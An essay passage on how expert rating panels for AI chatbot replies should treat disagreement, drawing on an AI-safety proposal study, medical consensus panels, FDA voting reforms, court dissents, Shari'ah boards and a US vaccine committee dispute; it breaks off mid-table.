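*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) recorded what AI safety researchers said to each other when they disagreed. The study was designed to test whether AI models can recognise good research proposals. Nobody can look up which proposals are good, so the study used the preferences of experienced researchers as the answer key.

Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored 135 proposals written by an AI model. Four researchers individually scored each set of three proposals, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair.

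| Preferences compared | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| All | 53% | 49% |
| Only those held with strong confidence | 59% | 68% |

Two people guessing would agree about half the time. Discussion did not raise overall agreement, but the preferences that researchers still held strongly afterwards were more widely shared. The 68% is a rough estimate because it comes from only 65 comparisons.

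For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals on which a strongly confident researcher's scores differed by at least two points out of five. They estimate that other researchers agree with these labels 77% of the time. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time.

Fable 5 also summarised the recorded discussions, drew up a list of causes and assigned one to each of 129 disagreements.

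| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| The proposal confused both researchers | 6% |
| It was unclear how far a proposal had to answer the original question | 5% |
| One researcher did not know of earlier work | 9% |
| They expected different results, for example about how well a technique would work | 23% |
| They gave different weight to importance, feasibility and novelty | 21% |
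| Other | 19% |

Misreading and unclear text or instructions accounted for 28% of the disagreements, and different priorities for 21%. A panel that treated every split as a clash of values would leave many simple mistakes uncorrected. These shares come from an AI model's reading of the conversations, and Baig and colleagues report no separate human count.

The 23% who expected different results do not fit neatly under error, missing information or different standards. Running the experiment might show who was right, but researchers have to choose a proposal first. A developer could label such a split an open factual question and return to it when the results arrive.

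Haste may have caused some of the misreading. The schedule allowed 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or six minutes each, plus about four minutes per proposal for discussion. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* doubted that this was enough time to form a considered opinion.

### Tests that separate the causes

A developer can learn much more about a split by going back to the experts who disagreed. The table shows what the developer would expect to find for each possible cause.

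| Test | Slip or unsettled opinion | Missing information | Different standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate the same reply again after a few weeks | The expert's score often changes | The score may change if the expert pictures another user | The score stays much the same |
| Add the missing facts | The split changes little | The split shrinks | The split remains |
| Ask for reasons and show them to the other experts | The expert corrects the score or gives no clear reason | The experts describe different users or facts | Each expert understands the other's reason but keeps the score |

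Having physicians rate the same cases twice could show whether HealthBench's 22.5% split rate comes from error or from different standards. If each physician independently makes a mistake 13% of the time, they will contradict their own earlier rating on about 23% of cases, whereas physicians who hold different standards but never make mistakes will never contradict themselves. A hundred repeated cases per physician would be enough to tell a rate near 23% from one near 5%. The two ratings need to be far enough apart for the physician to forget the first, because an expert who remembers it may repeat it.

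However, consistent scores don't prove that experts have different values. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may always read "helpful" as informative and another as emotionally supportive. Both would pass a re-rating test, but clearer instructions might lead them to agree.

A developer can test for missing information by writing several versions of the same case. For example, the user who mentions self-harm could be a teenager with nobody to turn to in one version and an adult already in treatment in another. If psychiatrists agree on each version but answer the two differently, the original split came from the missing details. Doctors similarly resolved the dispute over al-Ashqar's ruling on transplants by supplying a fact about sperm cells.

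Even then, the developer has only partly solved the problem, because real users will leave out the same details. The split may mean that the chatbot should ask a question before giving advice. It may also reveal a further dispute about what the chatbot should do when it cannot get those details. Expert C's demand for a reminder in every reply addressed that problem. Knowing that one user already had a psychiatrist might change Expert C's score for that reply, but not the general rule.

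When a dispute is about a medical fact, someone has to check that fact. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of errors in AI-written medical text, uses two kinds of reviewer for disputed labels. Medical experts apply their professional judgment, while fact-checkers compare the text with authoritative published sources. Keeping the two reviews separate would help a developer see whether a published source settles the dispute or whether the answer depends on a clinician's judgment.

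In *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (2026), four annotators labelled about 500 pairs of sentences and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label. They then judged whether each reason, including their own, supported its label. A label is probably a mistake if the annotator who gave it rejects their own reason, and probably a defensible reading if other annotators accept the reason.

In *ToxiREX* (2026), a study of toxic online comments, annotators classified their own disagreements. They had originally chosen exactly the same answers for 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and counted answers that could both be true as agreement, agreement was at least 72% on every question. Most of the remaining disagreements were subjective, and the annotators usually recognised the other person's reading as valid.

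Experts can also invent a good reason for their scores after the fact. Jafari and colleagues suggest asking them to state their approach before they start rating, and a developer could then check whether it predicts their scores on new replies. A similar check of Expert C's stated rule is already possible, because Jafari and colleagues have published the replies and ratings. Expert C gave 332 replies a 2 for boundaries, and the other 28 averaged about 3.6. If the rule explains the scores, the higher-scoring replies among those 28 should remind the user that they are talking to an AI, and few of the 332 should.

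## How discussion, voting and published dissent change a panel's judgment

### Agreement after discussion

Experts who hear each other's reasons may notice a mistake or learn a fact they lacked, but they may also defer to a colleague who sounds more certain. Their ratings move closer together in both cases, so a developer cannot tell from rising agreement alone whether the judgments have improved. Breart, Goodman and colleagues raised this problem in *Recommendations for Strengthening Consensus Development for Assessing Health Technologies*, after a 1989 workshop on medical consensus panels. They called for research on whether panelists' opinions really converged or whether panels agreed only on the least controversial points.

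Researchers can check whether discussion improves a panel's judgments by comparing them with an outside standard, such as the results of clinical trials, or by giving the same questions to separate panels. Suppose two panels each have three experts who would privately score a reply 3, 5 and 7. On one panel the strict expert persuades the others, and the final scores are 3, 3 and 4. On the other the lenient expert does, and the final scores are 6, 7 and 7. The spread within each panel has shrunk from four points to one, but the averages, both 5 before the meetings, are now 3.3 and 6.7. If discussion were leading experts towards a right answer, scores should also move closer together across panels.

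### Postal rounds against meetings

In the Delphi method, experts rate questions privately, receive a summary of the group's ratings and then rate again, without meeting. A nominal group meets between two rounds of private rating, much as RAND/UCLA panels do.

*A comparison of formal consensus methods used for developing clinical guidelines* (2006) compared the Delphi and nominal group methods. In England, 213 general practitioners and mental health professionals joined four Delphi groups and four nominal groups. They rated how appropriate antidepressants and three kinds of talking therapy were for three conditions.

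The groups that met agreed more closely, but their ratings matched the research evidence about as well as those of the postal groups. The odds ratio was 1.13, with a plausible range of 0.79 to 1.61, so a moderate effect in either direction is possible. The groups that met had already agreed more closely in the first round, before anyone met, so not all of the closer agreement was due to the meetings. The method did affect the advice, since the groups that met rated antidepressants and cognitive behavioural therapy more favourably.

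The Delphi ratings were more reliable, with kappas of 0.88 and 0.89, compared with 0.41 and 0.65 for the nominal groups. Group size may explain some of this, because postal groups are often larger and a median of many ratings depends less on any one person. Still, the result is consistent with the worry that separate meetings reach different conclusions. The researchers suggest a hybrid that would combine the reliability of Delphi with the main benefit of a meeting, which is that members learn why they disagree.

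### When separate panels judge the same questions

In the 1980s, Park, Fink and Brook asked three panels of physicians to rate the reasons for performing six medical and surgical procedures, before and after a meeting. Agreement generally improved but was far from complete. For all but one unusual procedure, the panelists agreed on 42% to 56% of the reasons and disagreed on 11% to 29%, with the rest in between.

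Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998), in *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse*, tested whether different RAND/UCLA panels reached the same verdicts. For each of two procedures, they chose three nine-member panels from lists of nominated experts, balancing the specialties.

| What the panels judged | Agreement between pairs of panels | Kappa across all three |
|---|---|---|
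| Whether heart surgery or a similar procedure was inappropriate | 94% to 96% | 0.52 |
| Whether the same heart procedures were necessary | 92% to 93% | 0.83 |
| Whether a hysterectomy was inappropriate | 70% to 88% | 0.51 |

The first row shows very high raw agreement but a mediocre kappa, which can happen when nearly all cases fall into one category. When Shekelle and colleagues applied each panel's criteria to real patients, the share of operations classed as inappropriate varied by 100%, so one panel would have flagged about twice as many as another. They concluded that the ratings could help compare groups of patients but should not by themselves direct an individual's care.

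Research funders have had the same problem. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, a study of European grant reviews, cites earlier studies in which panel discussion reduced disagreement among reviewers without making the final score more reliable. Discussion may also change few funding decisions, since *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites estimates that it moves only 10% to 13% of proposals across the funding line.

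NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, has twice sent some of its submissions to two separate committees. In 2014 it did this with 166 papers. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) reports that each committee accepted only about half of the papers the other accepted, compared with about 23.5% if they had decided at random. When the conference repeated the experiment in 2021, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) found that the committees reached different decisions on 23.0% of papers, compared with about 35% for random decisions. Since roughly 23% of papers were accepted, each committee again rejected about half of what the other accepted. Reviewers had discussed the papers in both years, so discussion did not prevent this disagreement, but neither result shows how much the committees would have disagreed without discussion.

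Baig and colleagues' study of AI safety researchers is more encouraging because the preferences people still held strongly after discussion were more widely shared. This suggests asking experts for both a new score and their confidence after a discussion.

### What discussion adds when members can ask questions

Discussion may do more good when it brings in new information. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts for advice on difficult decisions about drugs and medical devices, and members can question the agency's scientists and the manufacturer before they vote. Canen and Iaryczower (2024), in *Innovation Adoption by Committee*, built a statistical model of these meetings from 2007 to 2020. They estimated how often each of 15 committees would vote correctly, meaning for products that are safe and effective and against those that are not. In the model,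 removing almost all the questioning lowered the chance of a correct vote by more than ten percentage points for eight of the committees.

Nobody checked these estimates against later harm to patients. The model infers whether a product was good from what presenters said and how members justified their votes. It also assumes that presenters' answers are informative about the product, so it was likely from the start to find some value in more questioning. Members have no private information in the model, so the benefit it measures comes from questioning outsiders, not from members sharing what they know with each other.

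The same estimates show a limit to what discussion can do. In typical cases, four committees had less than a 50% chance of giving correct advice, and Canen and Iaryczower attribute this almost entirely to members' preferences. The cardiovascular committee was very good at rejecting bad products but also rejected many good ones, while the antimicrobials committee had the opposite problem. Members can learn how risky a drug is through discussion, but they may still disagree about whether it is worse to recommend a bad drug or reject a good one.

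For a panel that supervises AI, these studies support using the RAND/UCLA sequence, in which experts rate privately before and after the discussion. The developer should keep both sets of ratings. The second score is better if an expert changed it because a colleague pointed out an invented phone number, but the first may be closer to what the expert really thinks if they can't say why they changed it. A developer with eight experts could also split them into two groups of four for a sample of items and see whether discussion brings the groups' averages closer. *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding* describes a randomised trial in Australia in which scoring by two independent panels improved agreement and the reliability of funding decisions.

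### Voting in turn and voting at once

Until the end of July 2007, members of FDA committees voted aloud, one after another, explaining their votes as they went, so everyone except the first voter knew how some colleagues had voted. At a 1999 meeting on the painkiller Vioxx, the first member to vote said, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question."

Members have since voted simultaneously and explained their votes afterwards. The FDA's *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2007) gives two reasons for this. Early votes might influence later voters, perhaps without their noticing, especially in front of a passionate audience. Remarks during the vote might change the meaning of the question, so that members who voted "yes" were not all agreeing to the same thing. The FDA rejected secret ballots because it wanted the public to know what each expert thought.

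Urfalino and Costa (2010), in *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees*, point out that the reform made votes silent as well as simultaneous, first by a show of hands and later by machine. A member who votes aloud can attach a condition that changes what "yes" means, while a member who presses a button has to answer the question as written and can add the condition only in the explanation that follows. A developer who wants comparable labels and the reasons behind them would need both the vote and the explanation.

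Newham and Midjord (2021), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, analysed 10,466 votes on 813 questions about new drugs. Panels were unanimous on 48% of questions when members voted in sequence and 29% when they voted simultaneously. Newham and Midjord used the simultaneous votes to estimate how members voted when they could not see each other's choices. They concluded that about half the members took earlier votes into account, but that only about 9% of sequential votes went against the member's own assessment. The second figure is much lower because earlier votes usually matched that assessment.

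An estimated 55% of temporary members took earlier votes into account, compared with 38% of regular members. The difference matters for AI panels because many of their experts may be newcomers on short contracts.

### Why unanimity fell

Copying may not be the whole explanation. Chan and Markou, in *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, studied transcripts of 563 FDA committee meetings from 1999 to 2016, which included 1,091 votes. The share of unanimous votes fell from 45% to 26%. After allowing for differences in products, questions and committee membership, they estimated a smaller fall, to 32%.

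Chan and Markou also measured how widely each discussion ranged, using a computer program that placed words with similar meanings close together and calculating how much space each meeting's words took up. Discussions ranged more widely after the change, and this accounted for about half of the fall in unanimity. They attribute the wider discussion to members having more reason to find out what their colleagues know before voting if they will not see anyone else's vote. Members did address a slightly larger share of their questions to each other by name (9.9%, up from 8.0%), and speaking time became more equal.

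If that explanation is right, hiding the votes improves the discussion that comes before them. But a drug that is hard to evaluate can produce both a wide-ranging discussion and a split vote, so the link between the two doesn't prove that one caused the other.

Chan and Markou also looked at what happened to drugs that the committees had recommended and the FDA had approved.

| Later event | Approved after sequential votes | Approved after simultaneous votes |
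|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal over safety or effectiveness | 6 of 70 (8.6%) | 5 of 145 (3.4%) |
| First boxed warning, the FDA's most serious kind | 14 of 43 (32.6%) | 6 of 68 (8.8%) |
| Stronger boxed warning for a drug that already had one | 6 of 27 (22.2%) | 14 of 77 (18.2%) |

The committees recommended 72% of drugs after the change and 67% before, so they had not simply become more cautious. However, newer drugs had spent less time on the market, so their problems had less time to appear. Once Chan and Markou adjusted for this, only the fall in first boxed warnings was statistically significant. They estimated an increase in stronger warnings, but that estimate was very imprecise.

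Even the significant result has another possible explanation. The table's figures imply that the FDA put a boxed warning on 39% of the drugs in the earlier group at approval and 53% in the later one. If the agency had become quicker to warn, fewer of the remaining drugs would have needed a warning later, whatever their committees had advised. There is also no comparison group, because every committee changed its voting method on the same day. In the same period the FDA was tightening its conflict-of-interest rules, and that September Congress gave it new powers over drug safety. The fall in unanimity is therefore much better established than the improvement in advice.

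### Who speaks first

Simultaneous voting doesn't remove the influence of early speakers. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* examined divided votes by the FDA's panel on heart devices between 1997 and 2005. Members whose seats put them later in the speaking order were more likely to end up in the minority, whether the panel voted in turn or simultaneously.

Early speakers may seldom be outvoted because they shape the discussion. If experts simply copied earlier votes, late voters would seldom be outvoted, because they would join the majority. A moderator could change the speaking order for each item, or ask the expert whose private rating differs most from the others to begin.

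Software can easily hide experts' scores from each other until everyone has submitted. This would probably increase recorded disagreement, which a manager who judges a panel by its agreement rate could mistake for a decline in quality. A fall in unanimity from 45% to 26% would look like failure to that manager, even if some of the earlier agreement came from experts following their colleagues.

### How readers respond to a split

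Panels may hide disagreement because they expect readers to trust a divided panel less. The FDA gives unanimous advice more weight. Chan and Markou report that it follows 97.4% of its committees' unanimous recommendations and 81.8% of those with only a majority, though the difference may arise because unanimous committees had easier cases. The FDA has good reason to treat a narrow majority as weaker evidence when a question has a right answer.

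Experiments with the public suggest that the way uncertainty is expressed affects trust. In 2020 Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues published five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them run on the BBC News website. Participants read facts and figures on subjects such as unemployment and global warming, with or without a statement of how uncertain the information was. They noticed the uncertainty, but it only slightly reduced their trust in the figures and the source, mostly when it was expressed in words rather than as a numerical range.

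Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice reviewed the experiments on scientific uncertainty and found that reports of experts disagreeing tended to have negative effects on audiences, while error ranges and probabilities had positive effects or none. A chatbot that tells users "psychiatrists disagree about this" may therefore lose some of their trust. Giving the share of psychiatrists on each side might help, but the experiments dealt mainly with uncertain facts, and the share who hold a standard shows only how common that standard is.

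Courts are a closer comparison for contested normative questions. James Zink, James Spriggs and John Scott reported in 2009 that people were more willing to accept a US Supreme Court decision if they read that it was unanimous. But Michael Salamone's later survey experiments found that, in some circumstances, a dissent made people who disliked a ruling more willing to accept it, apparently because they saw it as a sign that the court had taken their side seriously. This partly supports Rescher's argument that publishing minority views can strengthen an institution's authority, at least among people who disagree with its decision.

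None of these studies settles whether a panel should hide a split. The trust a panel gains by appearing unanimous lasts only until somebody reveals the disagreement, as happened to the 1997 mammography panel within weeks. Users who are deciding for themselves also need to know about a split, even if it makes them trust the chatbot less.

### What dissent costs a court, and when it pays

Judges who disagree with their colleagues often keep quiet. In 2011 the legal scholars Lee Epstein, William Landes and Richard Posner called this "dissent aversion" and looked for its causes in US federal courts. Appeals judges dissented less in circuits with heavier caseloads, where writing a dissent takes time from other cases. Dissents also made work for colleagues, who wrote longer majority opinions when they had one to answer. Later courts rarely cited the dissents.

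Experts who rate chatbot replies face similar pressures, particularly if they are paid per item and must explain any dissent in writing. An interface that asks only the outvoted expert for reasons makes disagreeing more work than agreeing. Asking every expert for a short reason before anyone sees the result would spread that work evenly, and would show whether members of the majority agreed for the same reasons.

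A few dissents turn out to be very valuable. In 1940 the US Supreme Court ruled by eight votes to one that schools could expel Jehovah's Witness children who refused to salute the flag. Justice Harlan Fiske Stone dissented. Two years later, three members of the majority announced that they had been wrong, and in 1943 the Court reversed the ruling by six votes to three. The new majority consisted of Stone, the three justices who had changed their minds, and two who had joined the Court since 1940. Because the Court publishes how each justice voted, anyone can see that the result changed partly through persuasion and partly through new appointments.

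Famous cases like this one are a poor guide to how often dissents succeed, because people remember the dissents that won. Even when the law later moves to a dissent's position, that does not prove the dissent caused the change. Justice John Marshall Harlan's 1896 dissent against racial segregation is one of the best known in American law, but the Court did not cite it when it ruled against segregated schools in 1954. Courts rarely cite dissents, so most dissents probably have little effect on later law. The case for keeping a dissent record is that storing it costs little and nobody can tell in advance which objections will matter.

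### Two reasons for recording a rejected opinion

The Mishnah, a collection of Jewish law from about 200 CE, often names rabbis whose views lost. Its tractate Eduyot (1:5–6) contains an early debate about why it does so, given that the law follows the majority.

The first answer is that a later court may prefer the minority's opinion and rely on it. Under the same passage, a court can overturn another court's decision only if it is greater in both wisdom and number. Commentators have disagreed about how the two statements fit together. On one reading, a recorded minority opinion gives a later court more freedom, because the court can adopt a view that a recognised authority already held instead of inventing one.

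Rabbi Judah gives nearly the opposite reason, that recording a rejected opinion protects the majority's ruling. If someone later claims to have received a tradition that contradicts the accepted law, others can point to the record and reply that the tradition is real but comes from the rabbi who was outvoted.

Both reasons apply to a panel that labels AI outputs. The first applies when a developer relies on a minority view by adopting Expert C's standard and relabeling replies. The second applies when a new psychiatrist joins the panel, marks down replies that lack a reminder, and assumes nobody has thought of this standard before. The developer can then show that an earlier panel considered it and voted against it, so the new member can concentrate on whether anything has changed.

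A later panel can rely on a dissent only if the dissenter's reasoning is recorded in enough detail to apply to new replies. If the panel wants to show that an earlier panel rejected a view for good reason, it also needs the majority's answer, because a file with only the objections would make old disputes look unresolved.

### What to write down

A useful dissent record has four main parts. Expert C's low scores for boundaries illustrate them, although the entry in the last row is invented.

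| Part | Why it matters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The vote | Shows how close the decision was and whether the same expert keeps losing | Expert C gave a 2 and Expert A a 4 |
| The reasons | Let a later panel apply the dissenter's standard | The chatbot cannot know how isolated the user is |
| The premise in dispute | Separates the point of disagreement from everything the experts share | Whether a referral to a professional makes the chatbot's role clear enough |
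| What would change the dissenter's mind | Tells the developer whether research could help | Evidence that isolated users remember they are talking to an AI without a reminder |

The disputed premise should have its own entry because experts' reasons often include claims that nobody disputes. Expert A could agree that the chatbot knows little about the user and still think that a referral is enough. A developer who read only Expert C's reasons might commission a study of lonely users, even though the experts actually disagreed about what a chatbot owes those users.

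Breart and colleagues recommended that medical consensus statements include a definition of consensus and any minority opinions, both of which the Institute of Medicine also wanted from NIH panels. They also asked for the strength of agreement, the panel's reasoning and the research needed to resolve its remaining disagreements. Asking what research is needed is close to asking what would change a dissenter's mind, but it assumes that research could do so. On a contested normative question, a panel must also be able to record that no study would settle the matter.

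The four parts leave out how the panel produced its vote. *ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document (ACCORD) explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting consensus methods in medicine, covers this in item M9. It recommends that researchers describe how they gathered panelists' views and reached consensus, and explain any changes to a standard method. According to the guide, dropping a central feature of Delphi (anonymity, repeated rounds or controlled feedback) can introduce bias. By this standard, the record should also state whether experts voted privately, whether they had already discussed the item and how their scores changed. A two-to-one split is more informative to the developer if the experts voted in secret than if the third expert had just heard the other two.

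Writing all this for every disputed item would take too much work. The disagreements among HealthBench's physicians alone would require nearly 14,000 records. But an expert who applies a consistent standard repeats the same objection, so Expert C could explain the rule about reminders once, and the developer could attach that explanation to every reply it affects. Only the exceptions would need separate notes.

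Experts may find the last entry the hardest to write, since people seldom think about what would prove them wrong. Even a disappointing answer is useful. If Expert C replies that the reminder is a matter of honesty and that no evidence about users could make it unnecessary, another study would waste money, and the developer has to decide which standard its chatbot will follow.

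## Who should sit on the panel, who pays them, and whether experts should decide

### Doctors who perform the operation

A dissent record shows how one panel divided, but a panel with different members might have divided differently or not at all. RAND/UCLA panels offer some of the best evidence on how membership affects a panel's judgments, because they often include both specialists who perform a procedure and doctors who don't.

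*Effect of Panel Composition on Physician Ratings of Appropriateness* (Herrin, Etchason and colleagues, 1997) re-examined a nine-member panel on surgery for abdominal aortic aneurysm, a bulge in the body's main artery that can burst. Three members were vascular surgeons, who perform the operation. Across 782 types of patient, the surgeons' ratings of whether surgery was appropriate averaged 5.1 on a nine-point scale, compared with 4.5 for the other six physicians. Their ratings of whether it was necessary averaged 6.8, compared with 5.8 for the others. The surgeons' ratings were also closer to the guidelines of their own professional societies. Herrin and colleagues conclude that the difference between the surgeons and the other physicians explains why the panel's advice was so different from the societies'.

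The average for the whole panel was about 4.7. With six surgeons and three others, it would have been about 4.9. A RAND/UCLA verdict depends on fixed cut-offs, so even a change this small can alter the verdict on a treatment near one of them.

A survey of practising physicians, *Rating the Appropriateness of Coronary Angiography*, found a similar pattern for an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries after a heart attack. In uncomplicated cases, cardiologists who performed invasive procedures rated the examination more appropriate than other cardiologists and primary care physicians did. Physicians at hospitals that offered heart surgery also rated it more appropriate than those at other hospitals. Physicians who worked for health maintenance organisations, which have a reason to limit spending, rated it less appropriate.

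Self-interest could explain these results in both directions, but so could experience, because doctors who perform a procedure see the patients it helps. Doctors may also choose jobs that suit views they already hold. The differences were limited, too. Relias Media's *Physicians give mixed angiography ratings* reports that the surveyed physicians came within one point of the expert ratings for 17 of 20 types of patient.

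### Replacing two members

In the earlier invented example, a panel of nine accepted an AI model's answer by six votes to three, with ratings of 2, 2, 3, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8 and 9. If the developer replaced two of the experts who gave an 8 with two who would give a 2, the panel would reject the answer by five votes to four, and the median would fall from 7 to 3. Under the RAND/UCLA rule, both panels count as divided, so the answer stays uncertain. Abstaining on divided questions therefore also gives some protection against a change of members.

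New members can change a panel's verdict even if nobody chose them for their opinions. Suppose 70% of specialists and 40% of generalists would approve a reply. If the developer picks three experts at random from these groups, the chance that a majority approves depends on how many seats each group gets.

| Specialists | Generalists | Chance that the majority approves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 35% |
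| 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | 66% |
| 3 | 0 | 78% |

Giving two seats to specialists instead of generalists nearly doubles the chance of approval, though no doctor has changed their mind.

RAND usually balances the membership of its panels. *SEaRCH™ expert panel process* describes panels of five academics and four practising clinicians, chosen so that no specialty dominates. Some panels also balance viewpoints. *Guidance for post-discharge care following acute kidney injury* describes a ten-member panel that included two general practitioners from a professional group concerned with overdiagnosis. They were probably more likely than a kidney specialist to ask whether extra tests would help.

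Balancing specialties on a panel balances opinions only if opinions follow specialty. Experts A and C used different standards but were both psychiatrists, so a rule about specialties would not have ensured that the panel included both standards. A developer could instead ask candidates to rate a trial set of replies and recruit people whose ratings differ, but this would also make it easy for the developer to select the opinions it prefers.

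### Jurists on the bank's payroll

Islamic banks have long experience of this conflict. Islamic law forbids them to charge interest, so they offer leases, profit-sharing contracts and other products, and their customers want assurance that these comply with the law. To provide it, a bank has a Shari'ah supervisory board, a small group of jurists who review its products and certify the ones they find lawful. AAOIFI, a Bahrain-based body that sets standards for the industry, requires at least three members and makes their rulings binding on the bank. The bank pays the jurists, and under AAOIFI's standard its shareholders appoint them on the directors' recommendation.

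A bank can therefore look for lenient scholars and decline to reappoint strict ones, a practice critics call fatwa shopping. This is more troubling than a user shopping for a convenient answer, because the bank profits from a lenient ruling that its customers rely on.

A few scholars also hold a large share of the seats. The consultancy Funds@Work counted about 1,140 board positions around 2010 and found that 20 scholars held more than half of them. The two busiest held more than 80 each, so they cannot have had much time for any one bank. But losing one client matters less to a scholar who has 80, so the best-known jurists may find it easier to refuse a product. Few people know both Islamic law and modern finance, and banks would compete for them even if no bank wanted a lenient ruling.

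In 2007 Muhammad Taqi Usmani, who chaired AAOIFI's board of jurists, said about 85% of the Islamic bonds sold in the Gulf did not comply with Islamic law. Many issuers had promised to buy back the underlying assets at face value, which made the bonds resemble loans with a guaranteed return. Scholars paid by banks had approved these bonds. AAOIFI tightened its guidance the next year.

A lenient ruling may reflect legitimate disagreement among jurists rather than the influence of money. In one common arrangement, a bank sells a customer metal on credit and arranges its immediate resale, so the customer gets cash now and owes a larger sum later. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy ruled against this in 2009, but many supervisory boards continued to allow it. Classical jurists had disagreed about a similar transaction long before banks employed jurists. A better test than the ruling alone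 would be to compare what the same scholar approves for paying clients with what they write when no client is involved.

Malaysia has done more than most countries to limit this conflict of interest. Scholars there may serve only one institution in each part of the industry, and a national council's rulings override those of a bank's own board. A bank can no longer get a product approved just by finding three jurists willing to approve it. But the government now has a lot of influence over who sits on the national council.

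### Panels that AI developers appoint

An AI developer usually has more control over its expert panel than a bank has over its Shari'ah board, which can at least forbid a product. The developer recruits the experts, writes their instructions, pays them and decides what to publish. OpenAI set up a council of eight experts on well-being in October 2025 but said it would remain responsible for its own decisions.

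| Panel | Who chooses the members | Who pays | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's Shari'ah board | Shareholders, on the directors' recommendation | The bank | Rulings bind the bank |
| NIH consensus panel | A planning committee nominated them | NIH covered travel but paid no fee | No members with a stake in the topic or a declared position on it |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta chose the first co-chairs, who helped choose the others | A trust funded by Meta | Trustees cannot remove members for how they decide cases |
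| Developer's rating panel | The developer | The developer | Whatever the developer adopts |

Meta gave the Oversight Board's trust $130 million in 2019, so the company could not cut off a member's pay after an unwelcome ruling. The Board still depends on Meta for new money in the long run, but its members have published minority views against the company's decisions.

A developer can also bias a panel without meaning to. Many annotation projects drop raters who often disagree with the majority, because careless raters do that too. If a developer had applied this rule to the disclaimer ratings from Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists, Expert C would have been removed first. The remaining experts would have agreed much more, and the developer might have reported this as an improvement in quality. It is safer to remove raters for contradicting their own earlier ratings or missing planted factual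 errors.

Developers could borrow several protections from the other bodies in the table. They could pay experts the same whatever verdict they give, appoint them for fixed terms, and have a university or professional association choose them. These protections would cost little compared with training a model.

### The dismissal of a US vaccine committee

Letting a government appoint the panel creates its own risks. One example is the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), which advises the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on vaccines. Insurers must cover the vaccines it recommends at no cost to patients. On 9 June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members. He said the committee would "no longer function as a rubber stamp for industry profit-taking agendas", as California Insider's *Judge Blocks Appointees to RFK Jr.’s Vaccine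 Panel* reports. He named the first replacements two days after the dismissals.

The new committee soon changed several recommendations. In June 2025 it voted against flu vaccines containing thimerosal, a preservative. In September it moved the COVID-19 vaccine from routine use to "shared clinical decision-making", in which doctors and patients decide case by case. In December it voted eight to three to make hepatitis B vaccination, including the dose at birth, an individual decision for babies whose mothers test negative. The CDC bypassed the committee in January 2026 and cut the number of routine childhood vaccinations from 17 to 11.

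The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. US law requires such committees to be "fairly balanced" in their members' points of view and in relation to the committee's work. On 16 March 2026 District Judge Brian Murphy found that the new committee probably failed this test. Murphy (2026), in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, reviewed the members' qualifications and concluded that at most six of the 15 had meaningful experience with vaccines, including the two newest members, whose qualifications he assumed without examining them.

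The judge also compared the appointment procedures. Choosing members had traditionally taken about two years and involved a wide call for candidates, letters of recommendation, conflict-of-interest forms and review by a steering committee. Kennedy's first selection could have taken at most four months. Murphy blocked 13 appointments and suspended the three votes and the January schedule.

The government appealed only against the block on the 13 appointees. Woodward and Zorn (2026), in *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule*, told the appeals court that one judge had "frozen the architecture of the national immunization system". The court heard the case on 6 October. Raymond (2026), in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*, reports that Chief Judge David Barron criticised Murphy's order for not explaining what justified blocking the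 appointees. By then ACIP had not met since the March ruling. It had cancelled two meetings and was likely to cancel a third, planned for 21 to 23 October.

Kennedy's stated complaint was that the experts were too close to the industry they judged, which is also the complaint against Shari'ah scholars. A government can deal with that by examining each member's interests and excluding members from votes where they have a conflict. Dismissing everyone made the committee dependent on one official's choices. It also did not produce a single accepted set of recommendations, because the Academy of Pediatrics began publishing its own vaccination schedule.

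Replacing the whole panel at once also makes it hard to tell why the verdicts changed, since none of the members has judged the question before. A developer can avoid this by replacing only some members at a time. It can also have new members rate a sample of items that the old panel rated, before they see the old scores. If the two sets of ratings differ greatly, a change in the model's scores may come from the change of panel.

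### Why expertise may not settle the question

Even a balanced and independent panel may have no right to decide a contested normative question for other people. In 1973 the medical ethicist Robert Veatch gave the name "generalisation of expertise" to the mistake of assuming that someone who knows the facts of a subject also has authority over its value judgments. A cardiologist knows better than a patient how likely an operation is to add a year of life, but that doesn't make the cardiologist a better judge of whether the year is worth the pain and the risk.

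The political philosopher David Estlund argues in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that knowing better what ought to be done does not by itself entitle someone to rule others. His imagined reply to such an expert is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" People can reasonably refuse an expert's authority because any way of picking experts might also pick people who share a bias that nobody has noticed. Psychiatrists, for instance, mostly meet people who are already in treatment, which could affect how they think a chatbot should treat everyone else.

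People affected by a decision also have a claim to take part in making it. They bear any harm it causes, and they know things about their own lives that experts have to guess. Expert C's rule about disclaimers is based partly on what isolated users need, but the panel included no isolated users.

One possible answer to this objection is to tell experts what the affected people want. *The impact of patient preferences and costs on the appropriateness* describes how RAND researchers tried this with two panels that had already rated spinal manipulation for chronic pain. More than two years after giving their ratings, the panels met again, saw research on patients' preferences and on costs, and could change their ratings.

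| Panel | Experts | Ratings | Changed because of preferences | Changed because of costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
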